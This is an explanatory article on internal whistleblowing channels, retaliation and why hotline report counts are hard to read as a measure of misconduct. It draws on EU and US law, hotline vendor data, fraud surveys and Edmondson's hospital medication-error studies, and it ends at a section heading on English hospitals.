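# Internal whistleblowing channels and retaliation as predictors of uncovered misconduct

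## Internal reporting channels, retaliation and why report counts are hard to read

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by someone who learned of it through work. Most large organisations have internal reporting channels, which let staff report without going outside the organisation. These include telephone hotlines, web forms, board contacts and ombudspersons, who are officials that hear complaints independently of line management. Compliance departments track the report volume, usually as the number of reports per 100 employees, which seems like a natural measure of how much is going wrong.

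The number of internal reports is a poor measure of misconduct, at least on its own. People who see fraud often keep quiet, some because they expect retaliation, so the count varies with their fear as well as with the amount of fraud. This problem arises in banks, hospitals and AI companies. The question is what the use of internal channels, and the fear of using them, can predict about misconduct coming to light. Here, misconduct is "uncovered" if it comes to light and "hidden" otherwise, even if an employee knows about it but is too afraid to tell anyone.

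### From intake to closure

Suppose a warehouse clerk notices that her employer keeps paying a supplier for goods that never arrive. What happens after she reports this depends on the company and the country, but the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), sets out a sequence that works as a model.

The clerk's call may go to a designated person inside the company or to an outside firm that runs the hotline. Whoever takes it has seven days to acknowledge it. An impartial person or department, possibly the same one that took the call, then checks whether the allegation is accurate. That can mean asking the clerk for delivery slips, opening an internal investigation or, in a serious case, bringing in prosecutors. Within three months of the acknowledgement, the company must tell the clerk what it has done or plans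 to do, and why. Someone then closes the case, perhaps because the supplier has repaid the money or because the goods had been going to another depot. The company must keep a record of the report whatever the outcome.

Companies commonly record which investigated reports they found correct, in whole or part. The substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports in this group. It helps to filter out mistaken reports, but it depends on the judgment of the organisation under suspicion.

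In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the audit committees of listed companies (the directors who oversee the accounts) to set up complaint procedures. Under section 301, as quoted in the Journal of Accountancy (2010), these must cover "the receipt, retention, and treatment of complaints" about accounting and auditing, and must let employees submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2005) points out that neither the act nor the rules under it specify what the committee must do with a complaint after receiving it.

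Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counts 244 companies that, from 2008 on, disclosed a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline as a "material weakness", meaning a flaw in controls serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts. A company without a working hotline will have no hotline reports even if misconduct is common there.

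### Going outside, and staying nameless

The clerk could also take the matter to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public, which is called external whistleblowing. (EU lawmakers use "external reporting" only for reports to the authorities and treat publication separately.) The EU's directive lets her go straight to the authorities, although member states must encourage her to try the internal channel first if the company can deal with the problem effectively and she sees no risk of retaliation. If she goes public, she keeps her legal protection only when the authorities have already had her report and taken no appropriate action in time, or when she has reasonable grounds to fear a problem such as imminent danger to the public, destruction of evidence or collusion between an authority and the culprit.

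Whistleblowers often report internally before they go to a regulator. According to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank*, the US Supreme Court noted that 80% of people who had won whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first reported inside their organisation. That figure covers only people whose tips led to successful cases, so it doesn't show how many others reported internally and either got a satisfactory answer or gave up.

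In an anonymous report, nobody knows who the reporter is, while in a confidential one, the recipient knows and promises not to tell. Anonymity protects the reporter more, but it can cripple the investigation because investigators may have nobody to ask for details such as which invoices to pull. Confidentiality lets them keep asking the reporter questions, but the promise has exceptions. In *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), SEC staff warn that they may have to hand over documents that reveal a whistleblower's name in a court proceeding. The SEC also accepts anonymous tips, but an anonymous tipster who wants a reward must act through a lawyer and give their name before receiving the money.

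EU law has similar exceptions for official investigations and court cases, normally with notice to the reporter beforehand. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports, but an anonymous reporter who is later identified still qualifies for protection. None of this helps much when the content of a report identifies its author, as it can if only two clerks ever see the delivery slips. The EU duty of confidentiality therefore also covers any information from which others could deduce who the reporter is.

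### What counts as retaliation

Retaliation is harm that someone suffers because they reported. Dismissal is probably the easiest form to recognise. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, which also enforces whistleblower laws, counts any action by an employer that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. That can include denying overtime, leaving someone out of important meetings, mocking them, or falsely accusing them of poor work. EU law also lists some less obvious forms, including bad references, not renewing a temporary contract, and referral to a psychiatrist.

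OSHA uses a denied shift swap to illustrate retaliation. A worker tells her employer that she has called OSHA about a fire hazard the employer refused to fix. A few days later, the employer denies her request to swap shifts, although her colleagues can still swap theirs. The denial is an adverse action, and it is unlawful retaliation if the employer denied the request because of her call.

Most of the difficulty in proving retaliation is in showing that the employer acted because the worker reported. Employers turn down shift swaps for many reasons, and a manager who wants revenge can usually cite an acceptable one. The European Union addressed this by shifting the burden of proof. Once a worker shows that she reported and then suffered harm, courts must presume that the report caused the harm unless the employer proves otherwise.

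Retaliation can also be open. In November 2016, two employees of MiMedx, an American company, told corporate officials that it was "channel stuffing", or pushing more goods onto distributors than they can sell to book the revenue early. Audit Analytics reports that the company denied the allegation and sued the employees, who sued back over retaliation. A long internal investigation later found misconduct and concluded that the company needed to restate its accounts.

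### The general statutes

Besides requiring complaint procedures, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects the people who complain. Section 806, whose text appears in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, forbids public companies from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing an employee for reporting suspected fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The employee is protected even if mistaken, as long as they reasonably believed that the conduct broke the law. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay, but the employee must file a complaint within 180 days. The statute covers only a handful of fraud offences, the SEC's rules and federal law on fraud against shareholders. An employee who thinks a product is dangerous but sees no deception of investors needs protection from another law. This is one reason legislators keep writing separate statutes for particular industries, now including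 AI development.

Congress added financial rewards for whistleblowers in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under the U.S. Code's section on securities whistleblowers, a person who volunteers original information to the SEC receives between 10% and 30% of what the government collects, provided the resulting case brings sanctions of more than $1 million. Annual totals can be large and vary widely. In fiscal 2025 the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The following year it made 65 awards worth over $158 million, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

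Dodd-Frank also outlaws retaliation, on better terms for employees than Sarbanes-Oxley. It provides double back pay and allows at least six years to sue, rather than 180 days to complain. But it defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, said the property company fired him in 2014 shortly after he reported suspected violations to senior management. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not told the SEC, the ABA Journal reports. Sarbanes-Oxley would have covered his internal report, but he had missed the 180-day deadline, as Akin Gump notes.

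In American securities law, an employee who reports only internally has a weaker remedy against retaliation. The SEC's award rules, however, somewhat encourage internal reporting. A whistleblower who tells the company first can still claim an award by also reporting to the SEC within 120 days, and using the internal system can raise the award percentage.

The European Union's directive is wider in most respects. It requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, the environment, public health and data protection, but it does not offer rewards for reporting.

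### The arithmetic of a report count

All of these laws aim to get more people to report. Whether they succeed is hard to see from the number of reports, for a reason that fits on one line:

reports = incidents × share noticed × share of those reported

The last factor is the reporting rate. A company knows only the left-hand side, the number of reports, and cannot work out three unknowns from one number. The two shares can also vary greatly between workplaces.

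Two firms of the same size can differ both in how much misconduct staff notice and in how much of it they report. If staff at firm A notice 40 incidents in a year and report half of them, the firm receives 20 reports and 20 incidents stay hidden. If staff at firm B notice 80 and report one in ten, it receives 8 reports and 72 incidents stay hidden. Firm A looks two and a half times as bad as firm B on a chart of hotline reports, even though it has half as much misconduct and knows about a much larger share of it.

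The hidden totals are, if anything, too low, because they leave out incidents that nobody noticed. If staff at both firms notice four out of five incidents, the true totals are 50 and 100, and the hidden totals rise to 30 and 92.

Trends in report counts mislead in the same way. Suppose firm A's managers sack somebody for using the hotline, and the reporting rate there drops to one in ten. Firm B gets new managers who win the staff's trust, and its rate rises to a half. Reports would fall at firm A and rise at firm B even though misconduct stayed the same at both.

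| | Noticed incidents | Reporting rate | Reports | Hidden incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Firm A after the sacking | 40 | 10% | 4 | 36 |
| Firm B | 80 | 10% | 8 | 72 |
| Firm B under new managers | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 |

Firm A can now tell its board that complaints have fallen by 80%. Firm B has to explain why they have risen fivefold.

The equation also makes the data look cleaner than they are, because it treats every report as one real incident. Some reports are duplicates or misunderstandings, and some come from people who file obsessively. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two individuals who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The raw total depends to a large extent on those two people's habits, which makes it a poor measure of securities fraud. Company hotlines have a milder version of this problem.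 Many firms take personnel complaints and safety concerns on the same line as reports of accounting fraud, so two firms with equal counts may be counting different things.

### Two readings of a high count

A firm may log many reports because it has a lot of wrongdoing or because its staff are unusually willing to speak up. These explanations can be tested because they make opposite predictions about what happens later. If managers fix whatever staff report and one in ten hidden incidents eventually leads to a lawsuit, more wrongdoing at the same reporting rate would lead to more lawsuits, while a higher reporting rate for the same amount of wrongdoing would lead to fewer.

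If firms differ only in how much wrongdoing they have, and staff everywhere report half of what they notice, firms with more reports can also expect more lawsuits. At a rate of one lawsuit per ten hidden incidents, a firm with 20 reports has 20 hidden incidents and can expect two lawsuits, while a firm with 8 reports has 8 hidden incidents and can expect 0.8.

Now suppose two firms each have 40 noticed incidents and differ only in how willing employees are to report them. If one in ten unreported incidents leads to a lawsuit, the firm with 20 reports has 20 unreported incidents and can expect two lawsuits, while the firm with 8 reports has 32 and can expect 3.2. In this example, more reports go with fewer lawsuits. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found the same pattern in company hotline records, according to Audit Analytics' summary of their work.

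A result in that direction counts against the simple view that reports measure wrongdoing, but it doesn't prove that the channel prevents lawsuits. If managers fixed nothing and one incident in ten ended in court whether or not anyone reported it, firm A, with its 40 incidents, would face four lawsuits, and firm B, with 80, would face eight. Firm A would have more reports and fewer lawsuits even though its hotline prevented none. This would happen if well-run firms had both less misconduct and staff who were more willing to report it, which seems plausible.

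An employee who expects colleagues to report a fraud may decide not to commit it, so a good channel could eventually reduce both incidents and reports. A low count can therefore mean that employees are afraid to report, that they would have behaved well anyway, or that the channel has deterred misconduct.

### How fear makes a bad organisation look clean

Report counts can mislead more seriously if reporting rates fall as misconduct rises than if they vary at random. A manager who is padding invoices has more reason than an honest one to punish a clerk who asks about them, and often controls her pay and her next reference. If fear reduces the reporting rate by a larger factor than misconduct increases, the organisation with more misconduct receives fewer reports. Firm B, for example, has twice as much misconduct as firm A but a fifth of its reporting rate, so it receives 60% fewer reports.

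Even infrequent punishment can discourage employees from reporting suspicions. A MiMedx employee who saw the company sue two colleagues had an obvious reason to keep a similar suspicion private.

Counting cases of retaliation instead of reports does not solve the problem, because an organisation can only retaliate against people who have spoken up. Suppose firm A receives 20 reports in a year and mistreats one reporter in five, while firm B receives 8 and mistreats half of its reporters. Both firms have four cases of retaliation that year, while a firm that has frightened everyone into silence has none.

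Besides fear, IZA World of Labor's *Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations* lists unfamiliarity with the procedure and the expectation that nothing will come of a report as reasons people stay quiet. A speak-up culture, in the usual sense, therefore requires staff to believe that raising a concern is safe and that it will lead to action, and a poster with a hotline number doesn't give them either belief.

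The same summary mentions moral reluctance, which is probably strongest where people believe they serve a vital cause. For example, a fieldworker at a famine relief charity might find that the country director has been inflating the number of people fed. If she reports it, donors may leave, and then some people will go hungry. The false figures can therefore look like a necessary shortcut, and she may never think of them as misconduct, which lowers the share of incidents that anyone notices. If she does recognize the misconduct, her colleagues may treat a complaint as an attack on the work and on them. She could then stay silent even if she honestly says she doesn't fear retaliation from management. Ostracism appears in both the American and the European lists of retaliation, but it is hard to bring a case over being shunned by coworkers.

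## Company hotline records compared with lawsuits, fines and detected fraud

Companies rarely let outsiders see their hotline records, so for a long time nobody could check whether firms with more reports later had more trouble. NAVEX Global, the world's largest provider of hotline systems, gave two accounting professors, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, limited access to its clients' files. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American firms. They could see each report's subject, how much information it contained, how often managers opened it and how the review ended, but not what reporters had written or anyone's name.

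### What staff report, and which firms hear least

More than half of the reports (54.9%) concerned personnel matters such as harassment, discrimination and breaches of HR policy, so a firm's report volume is mostly a count of personnel complaints. Another 15.7% concerned business integrity, which includes bribery, conflicts of interest and falsified records. Misuse of company assets made up 11.8% and workplace safety 8.1%, while 8.7% had no classification. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a complaint procedure. That is about 14,000 reports, or roughly 14 per firm, in records that run from 2004 to 2017 (Welch 2020, *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*).

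The mix of reports also shifted, probably more because people's willingness to report changed than because the amount of misconduct did. Accounting's share fell after 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act began to reward people for reporting securities fraud to the SEC. The share of personnel reports peaked in 2017, around the time of the #MeToo movement. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, ask whether harassment suddenly increased that year or people became more willing to complain about it, and the second explanation seems far more likely.

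Stubben and Welch count a firm as an active user of its reporting system if it receives many reports, the reports contain a lot of information and managers review them often. Active users tend to be older and more profitable. Firms with entrenched managers, who are protected by governance rules that limit shareholders' power over them, use their systems less. Stubben and Welch (2018) note in *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* that fast-growing firms also use theirs less. Pelletier (2019), in *Whistleblower Hotlines*, quotes a draft of the study in which the same is true of firms with weak internal controls.

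Firms with low hotline use also tend to have large "discretionary accruals", accounting entries that depend on managers' judgment and that researchers treat as a possible sign of profit manipulation. This would fit if firms with more to hide received fewer reports from their staff. The paper suggests that such firms may choose not to promote their hotlines, but it also allows that a busy hotline may discourage managers from manipulating profits.

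Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many leadership teams had set a "goal" of zero reports, which a company can reach by not telling staff that the hotline exists. Other executives have tried to prevent reports by changing the hotline's phone number.

### Lawsuits, settlements and fines

The best-known numbers from this research date from 2018 and are based on 1.2 million records from over 900 companies. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compares firms whose use of the system differs by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely firms are spread around the average. If use followed a bell curve, an average firm that increased its use by one standard deviation would pass about a third of all firms.

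| Period after the reports | Pending material lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The estimates changed slightly between drafts. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives one-year figures of 3.8% and 9.1%, which also come from a 2018 version.

The published 2020 paper uses the larger sample and adds data on government fines from the research group Good Jobs First. Its abstract states, without giving figures, that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. Welch's trade article of the same year says that a modest increase in reporting saves up to $8 million in fines, and that active users received 46% fewer negative news stories. Neither number is comparable with the 2018 percentages, because the $8 million is only the top of a range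 and the 46% compares active users with inactive ones instead of firms one standard deviation apart.

The link between hotline use and lawsuits is weak for any single company. A company that would otherwise expect 25 material lawsuits next year could expect 24 if it used its hotline one standard deviation more. An insurer or investor would learn very little from that difference. The settlement figures look more useful, since a fifth off a $100 million bill is $20 million, but they are probably less reliable because a few enormous cases can dominate the totals.

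### Whether the hotline deserves the credit

Stubben and Welch take the lower number of lawsuits as a sign that managers use the reports to deal with problems early. In the 2018 data, firms with busy hotlines had no more external whistleblowing than others, and Welch later wrote that they had fewer whistleblower reports to OSHA. External reports, by contrast, seem to be followed by more lawsuits and worse performance, according to earlier work by Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal that Stubben and Welch cite.

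As the example of firms A and B showed, well-run firms could have busy hotlines and few lawsuits even if the hotlines prevented nothing. The active users in this study were older, more profitable and better governed. The regressions control for related variables, but not for unmeasured traits, such as how well a chief executive takes bad news. The 2018 measure of use makes this problem worse because it includes how often managers read the reports, and managers who read every complaint are probably careful about contracts and safety rules too. The published abstract links lawsuits and fines to report volume alone, which avoids the problem with counting managers' reading, but unmeasured differences between firms could still explain the result.

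An effect of 3.9% is also small enough that a modest unmeasured difference between firms could explain all of it. The larger three-year figures could mean that the benefits of early fixes grow over time, but they could also reflect good management, which tends to last that long.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Extra misconduct tends to raise both reports and lawsuits, which would hide some of the benefit of a good channel. The hotline's true effect could therefore be larger than 3.9% or zero, depending on which bias is stronger, and comparing firms can't establish which one is.

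Even proof that hotline use reduces lawsuits would not prove that it reduces misconduct. A manager who hears about harassment through the hotline can keep the company out of court by dismissing the harasser or by paying the victim to leave quietly. Every report also leaves a written record that a plaintiff's lawyers could demand, which Stubben and Welch mention as a reason some managers dislike hotlines. More reports should make some lawsuits easier for plaintiffs to win, so the lower settlements are a little surprising and somewhat encouraging.

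All the data come from clients of one vendor, NAVEX, which has an obvious interest in the results. In its marketing paper *Whistleblowing & Corporate Reputation*, NAVEX promises readers up to 46% fewer negative stories and up to $8 million less in fines. This interest doesn't make the research wrong, but nobody can repeat the analysis on the same records without NAVEX's permission. Its clients may also differ from companies that run their own hotline or barely have one.

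*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) follows the same firms over time, using employee whistleblower cases from US government files. After the allegations, the accused firms cut back on financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance compared with control firms, and the difference lasted for at least two years. This is better evidence that whistleblowing changes behaviour, but these cases had reached the government, where the threat of punishment is greater than with a call to the company's own hotline. Firms may also attract allegations when their conduct is at its worst, in which case some improvement would follow anyway.

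Later research on internal channels has mostly covered other topics. *Corporate whistleblowing systems in the digital era* (Rahmatdi, 2023) studied European companies and found signs that auditors change their fees when a client introduces a whistleblowing system. This suggests auditors think the systems matter, but the study didn't test whether they reduce lawsuits.

### Secondhand reports

Stubben and Welch's follow-up, which used the same vendor's records, complicates the claim that more reports are better. They separated firsthand reports from secondhand ones, in which the reporter passes on information learned from others. Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. Firms with more secondhand reports from employees also had fewer lawsuits and lower settlements the following year, but they did not find this correlation for firsthand reports.

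Although an eyewitness should know more, secondhand reports prove valid more often than firsthand ones because, according to the study, the two groups report different things. Firsthand reports include many minor grievances, such as a broken thermostat. Someone who passes on a colleague's story more often reports something serious, such as embezzlement, and has usually checked it a little first. Compliance officers also told Welch that many valid firsthand reports are never made because the people affected fear retaliation. If so, the records are missing some of the best evidence, and some of the remaining reports come from people with less to lose.

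Reports with few details were also particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Some employees apparently submit a vague report to see who responds, then tell the full story in conversation. This finding fits poorly with the 2018 measure of active use, which gave firms credit for detailed reports. A compliance officer who starts with the longest and most direct complaints may therefore be leaving the important ones until last.

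### What counts as a normal number of reports

Compliance departments usually compare their report volume with a benchmark, and the most widely available one again comes from a vendor. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record. The figure was 1.57 in each of the two previous years and 1.26 in 2021, during the pandemic.

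The middle 80% of organisations record between 0.3 and 13.6 reports per 100 employees, a factor of about 45. Misconduct is unlikely to vary that much, so most of the spread probably comes from how willing people are to report and what the organisation writes down. Organisations that log only web and telephone reports have a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, compared with 2.36 for those that also log emails, walk-ins and conversations with managers. A company could therefore double its count by asking managers to write up the complaints they already hear.

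NAVEX also leaves out every organisation with fewer than ten reports in the year. The cutoff makes statistical sense, but it removes any organisation that has so few reports because staff are too frightened to call. It distorts the comparison most for small firms, because a company with 500 employees needs at least two reports per 100 employees to be included, which is already above the overall median.

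Accounting reports make up a much larger share of all reports, and workplace complaints a much smaller share, at organisations with the lowest report volumes than at other organisations. So when one firm has ten times as many reports as another, most of the extra reports are probably about disputes between colleagues. The number of accounting or safety reports would be a better guide to those problems than the total, but few firms receive enough of them for a yearly comparison to mean much.

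The median substantiation rate was 44% in 2025, two points lower than the year before. For reports of retaliation it was 16%. Some of these complaints are surely mistaken, but the organisation is judging whether its own managers punished someone for reporting, and it has a strong incentive to find that they didn't. The low rate could therefore reflect unfounded complaints or lenient investigations, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which.

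Evidence from outside NAVEX gives some support to the view that high report volumes can be a good sign. The Australian corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), which does not sell hotlines, reviewed companies' whistleblower programmes and found that those with more mature practices generally had more disclosures per 100 employees. Mature programmes may also record disclosures more completely, so the higher rates don't prove that their staff are more willing to speak up. The review also found that 14% of companies had not made anyone responsible for protecting whistleblowers from harm, and 58% had not asked employees for feedback on the programme or the speak-up culture in the past year.

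### Frauds that came to light

Another approach is to start with known frauds and ask how they were discovered. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, does this every two years by asking its members about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, and internal audit, the next most common method, exposed 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds. Most of the other tips came from customers and suppliers.

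Not all of these tips came through a hotline. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor, and a hotline count misses those reports unless the supervisor passes them on. Among whistleblowers who used a formal channel, web forms (46%) and email (34%) have overtaken the telephone (23%).

The median loss was $100,000 at organisations with hotlines and $150,000 at those without, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months instead of 17. People who sell or run hotlines often quote these figures, but ACFE makes the same comparison for 17 other controls, and all 18 are associated with lower losses.

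| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Duration with it | Duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

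Employee support programmes, which typically offer services such as counselling, are associated with a 36% lower median loss, slightly better than the 33% for hotlines. Counselling may keep a few people in debt from stealing, but a simpler explanation is that well-run organisations tend to have support programmes, hotlines and smaller frauds. Hotlines are associated with faster detection, as one would expect if they helped to expose fraud, while support programmes are not. But organisation size confounds this comparison too. Only 24% of victims with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones, so comparing organisations with and without hotlines partly means comparing large organisations with small ones.

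A deeper problem is that ACFE's members can only describe frauds that somebody found. Suppose two companies each suffer the same five frauds, costing $20,000, $60,000, $100,000, $150,000 and $400,000. The company without a hotline finds only the three largest, because losses of that size are hard to miss, and its median detected loss is $150,000. At the company with a hotline, staff report all five, and the median is $100,000. These are the same medians that ACFE found, yet the hotline in this example did not reduce losses. It uncovered two more frauds, which is valuable, but it also makes the company look more prone to fraud, with five known cases against three. A hotline that exposed large frauds by senior executives would distort the median upward instead.

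Percentages of known cases can also mislead when they aren't compared with a base rate. ACFE says that employees were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip if their organisation offered fraud awareness training, since 71% of employee tipsters had such training and 29% did not. But 67% of all the victim organisations trained their employees, so trained staff would supply about two-thirds of the tips even if the training had no effect. After adjusting for this, trained employees were only about 20% more likely to submit a successful tip.

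ACFE's figures are a better guide to how hotlines catch theft by junior employees than to how they deal with misconduct that benefits the organisation. In 90% of its cases someone stole or misused their employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. Employers usually want to know about theft, but they may be less eager to learn that their own sales figures are false, particularly if the people who would receive the report falsified them. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for ordinary employees.

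### How much fraud stays hidden

The most cited work on frauds by the company itself is a 2010 study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. It showed that employees detect and report misconduct more often than auditors, analysts or the media do, according to a summary by Soltes in *The Difficulty of Being Good*. Employees who report misconduct can face retaliation. Sherron Watkins, who raised the alarm inside Enron, later said that the chief executive tried to fire her after learning that she had written an anonymous report, as Rahmatdi recounts. Her case is famous because Enron collapsed. Someone who lost their job over a fraud that never came out would not appear in any study of detected frauds, so such studies can't show how often retaliation keeps a fraud hidden.

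*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the fall of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, these clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) looked for similar frauds at them. The study counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so companies could not have behaved better in anticipation of the scrutiny.

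The method needs only one formula:

share of firms committing fraud = share committing fraud and caught ÷ chance that a fraud is caught

The first term on the right is observable, and the second can be estimated from the Andersen episode. Suppose that old frauds came to light at 9% of former Andersen clients and at 3% of other companies. If both groups had cheated equally often, at least 9% of the other companies must have been cheating, and ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of them. A third is an upper limit because even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients will have missed some frauds.

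The estimated chance of detection depends on what counts as fraud. It was 29% for securities frauds that auditors exposed, 34% for accounting restatements, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for cases that led to SEC accounting enforcement. Dyck and colleagues give the most weight to the first two estimates, where the experiment has the most statistical power, and settle on 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. On that basis, they estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year (7% to 14%). They stress that this is alleged fraud, since nearly all such cases settle before a court rules on intent.

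The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Despite the Enron scandal, earlier studies support this assumption. They found that Andersen's clients did not restate their accounts more often than similar companies with other auditors. If Andersen's clients were in fact more dishonest, the paper overstates how much fraud is hidden. In the example above, if only 6% of the other companies had been cheating, ordinary scrutiny would have caught half of them and missed the other half.

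ACFE's 43% is the share of detected fraud that tips expose, and their share of all fraud may be much smaller. If tips also exposed 43% of the frauds that come to light at large listed companies, and only a third of frauds at those companies come to light, tips would expose about 14% of the total and employees' tips about 8%. This estimate is crude because it combines data on thefts from employers around the world with data on American companies misleading their investors.

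The same estimates suggest that a clean record is only weak evidence that a company is honest. Suppose a large company has a 10% chance of committing securities fraud in a given year, and any fraud has a one-third chance of being caught. If no fraud is detected, the chance that the company was committing it falls only to about 7%.

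## Incident reporting rates in hospitals and aviation

Company hotline records lack an independent count of what went wrong. Hospitals can get a partial one, because a reviewer reading a patient's chart may find that the wrong drug was given, whether or not anyone reported it. Hospitals and airlines mostly collect reports of mistakes and dangers rather than offences. Many concern near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody got hurt. An honest mistake should be easier to admit than a fraud, so if fear distorts these counts, it probably distorts hotline counts more.

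### Better-led units recorded more drug errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, tested whether well-run hospital units have fewer medication errors. Her 1996 paper opens with a heart surgery patient whose drip bag held lidocaine instead of heparin, a blood thinner. At least six professionals had been responsible for the patient by the time an evening nurse noticed the mistake. Safety on a ward therefore depends on colleagues catching one another's errors, and Edmondson expected good teams to do this better.

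According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the paper, trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight randomly chosen units at two teaching hospitals. They read charts and visited the units daily, and collected confidential written reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about their unit's leadership and working relationships.

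The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, and they found more in the units that staff rated more highly. The error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached staff and 0.76 with how well staff thought their unit performed.

Good managers presumably don't cause medication errors, so Edmondson suspected that their staff hid fewer of them. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey results, observed and interviewed staff in each of the eight units, then ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. In the punitive units, a nurse who had made an error might be "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", as one nurse put it in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001).

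The way the investigators learned of each error also points to concealment. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that chart review also found, which could easily be chance. Unpreventable drug reactions had no relationship with leadership, which counts against the idea that the better-led units simply had sicker patients or more thorough paperwork.

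However, the sample had only eight units, so a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson acknowledges that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. Open units may make as many errors as others but admit a larger share of them, or they may make fewer errors and admit a much larger share.

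In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) later introduced the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that it is "safe for interpersonal risk taking", meaning that members are confident the team won't embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. According to a summary by Psych Safety, Edmondson distinguishes this from cohesiveness, because a close-knit group may suppress disagreement. Psychological safety is also narrower than a speak-up culture, which includes the expectation that somebody will act on a report.

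Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that these differences arise in groups of about four to 20 people and vary between wards of the same hospital. A hospital-wide average can therefore combine a ward where staff are afraid to speak up with one where they speak openly.

### Whether safer-feeling teams report more errors

Later research has not settled the question. Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, searched eight databases and found only nine studies that compared psychological safety with objective safety outcomes. Eight of the nine were American, and 88% of the participants were nurses. Five studies found a significant link, but the direction varied. In two of them, one Belgian and one American, teams with more psychological safety reported fewer errors, the opposite of what Edmondson saw. Because both studies counted only reported errors,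 these teams may have made fewer mistakes or just reported fewer of them.

Infection counts depend less on staff's willingness to report than error counts do. In one of the nine studies, psychological safety had no significant link with infections from catheters and central lines. In another, errors tended to fall after heart surgery teams had teamwork training, but error reports did not rise significantly. The researchers speculated that staff had stopped reporting minor errors because they now discussed them with each other, in which case a low count of reports would be a good sign.

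Even people who feel safe may not use the channel. Montgomery and colleagues describe a radiation oncology department where doctors felt safest but were less likely to use the incident reporting system than colleagues in other professions. A 2026 study of surgical departments, *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities*, also found favourable views of safety but fairly low reporting. More experienced staff in those departments were more likely to have filed a report in the previous year, so a ward's report count may depend partly on who works there.

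A larger study, *Speaking Up and Taking Action* (Bahadurzada, Kerrissey and Edmondson, 2024), gives more support to Edmondson's idea. In repeated surveys of 14,943 health workers, psychological safety was associated with more safety improvement, particularly where staff treated problems as something to solve together. But the surveys don't establish that fewer patients came to harm.

### English hospitals with many and few reports

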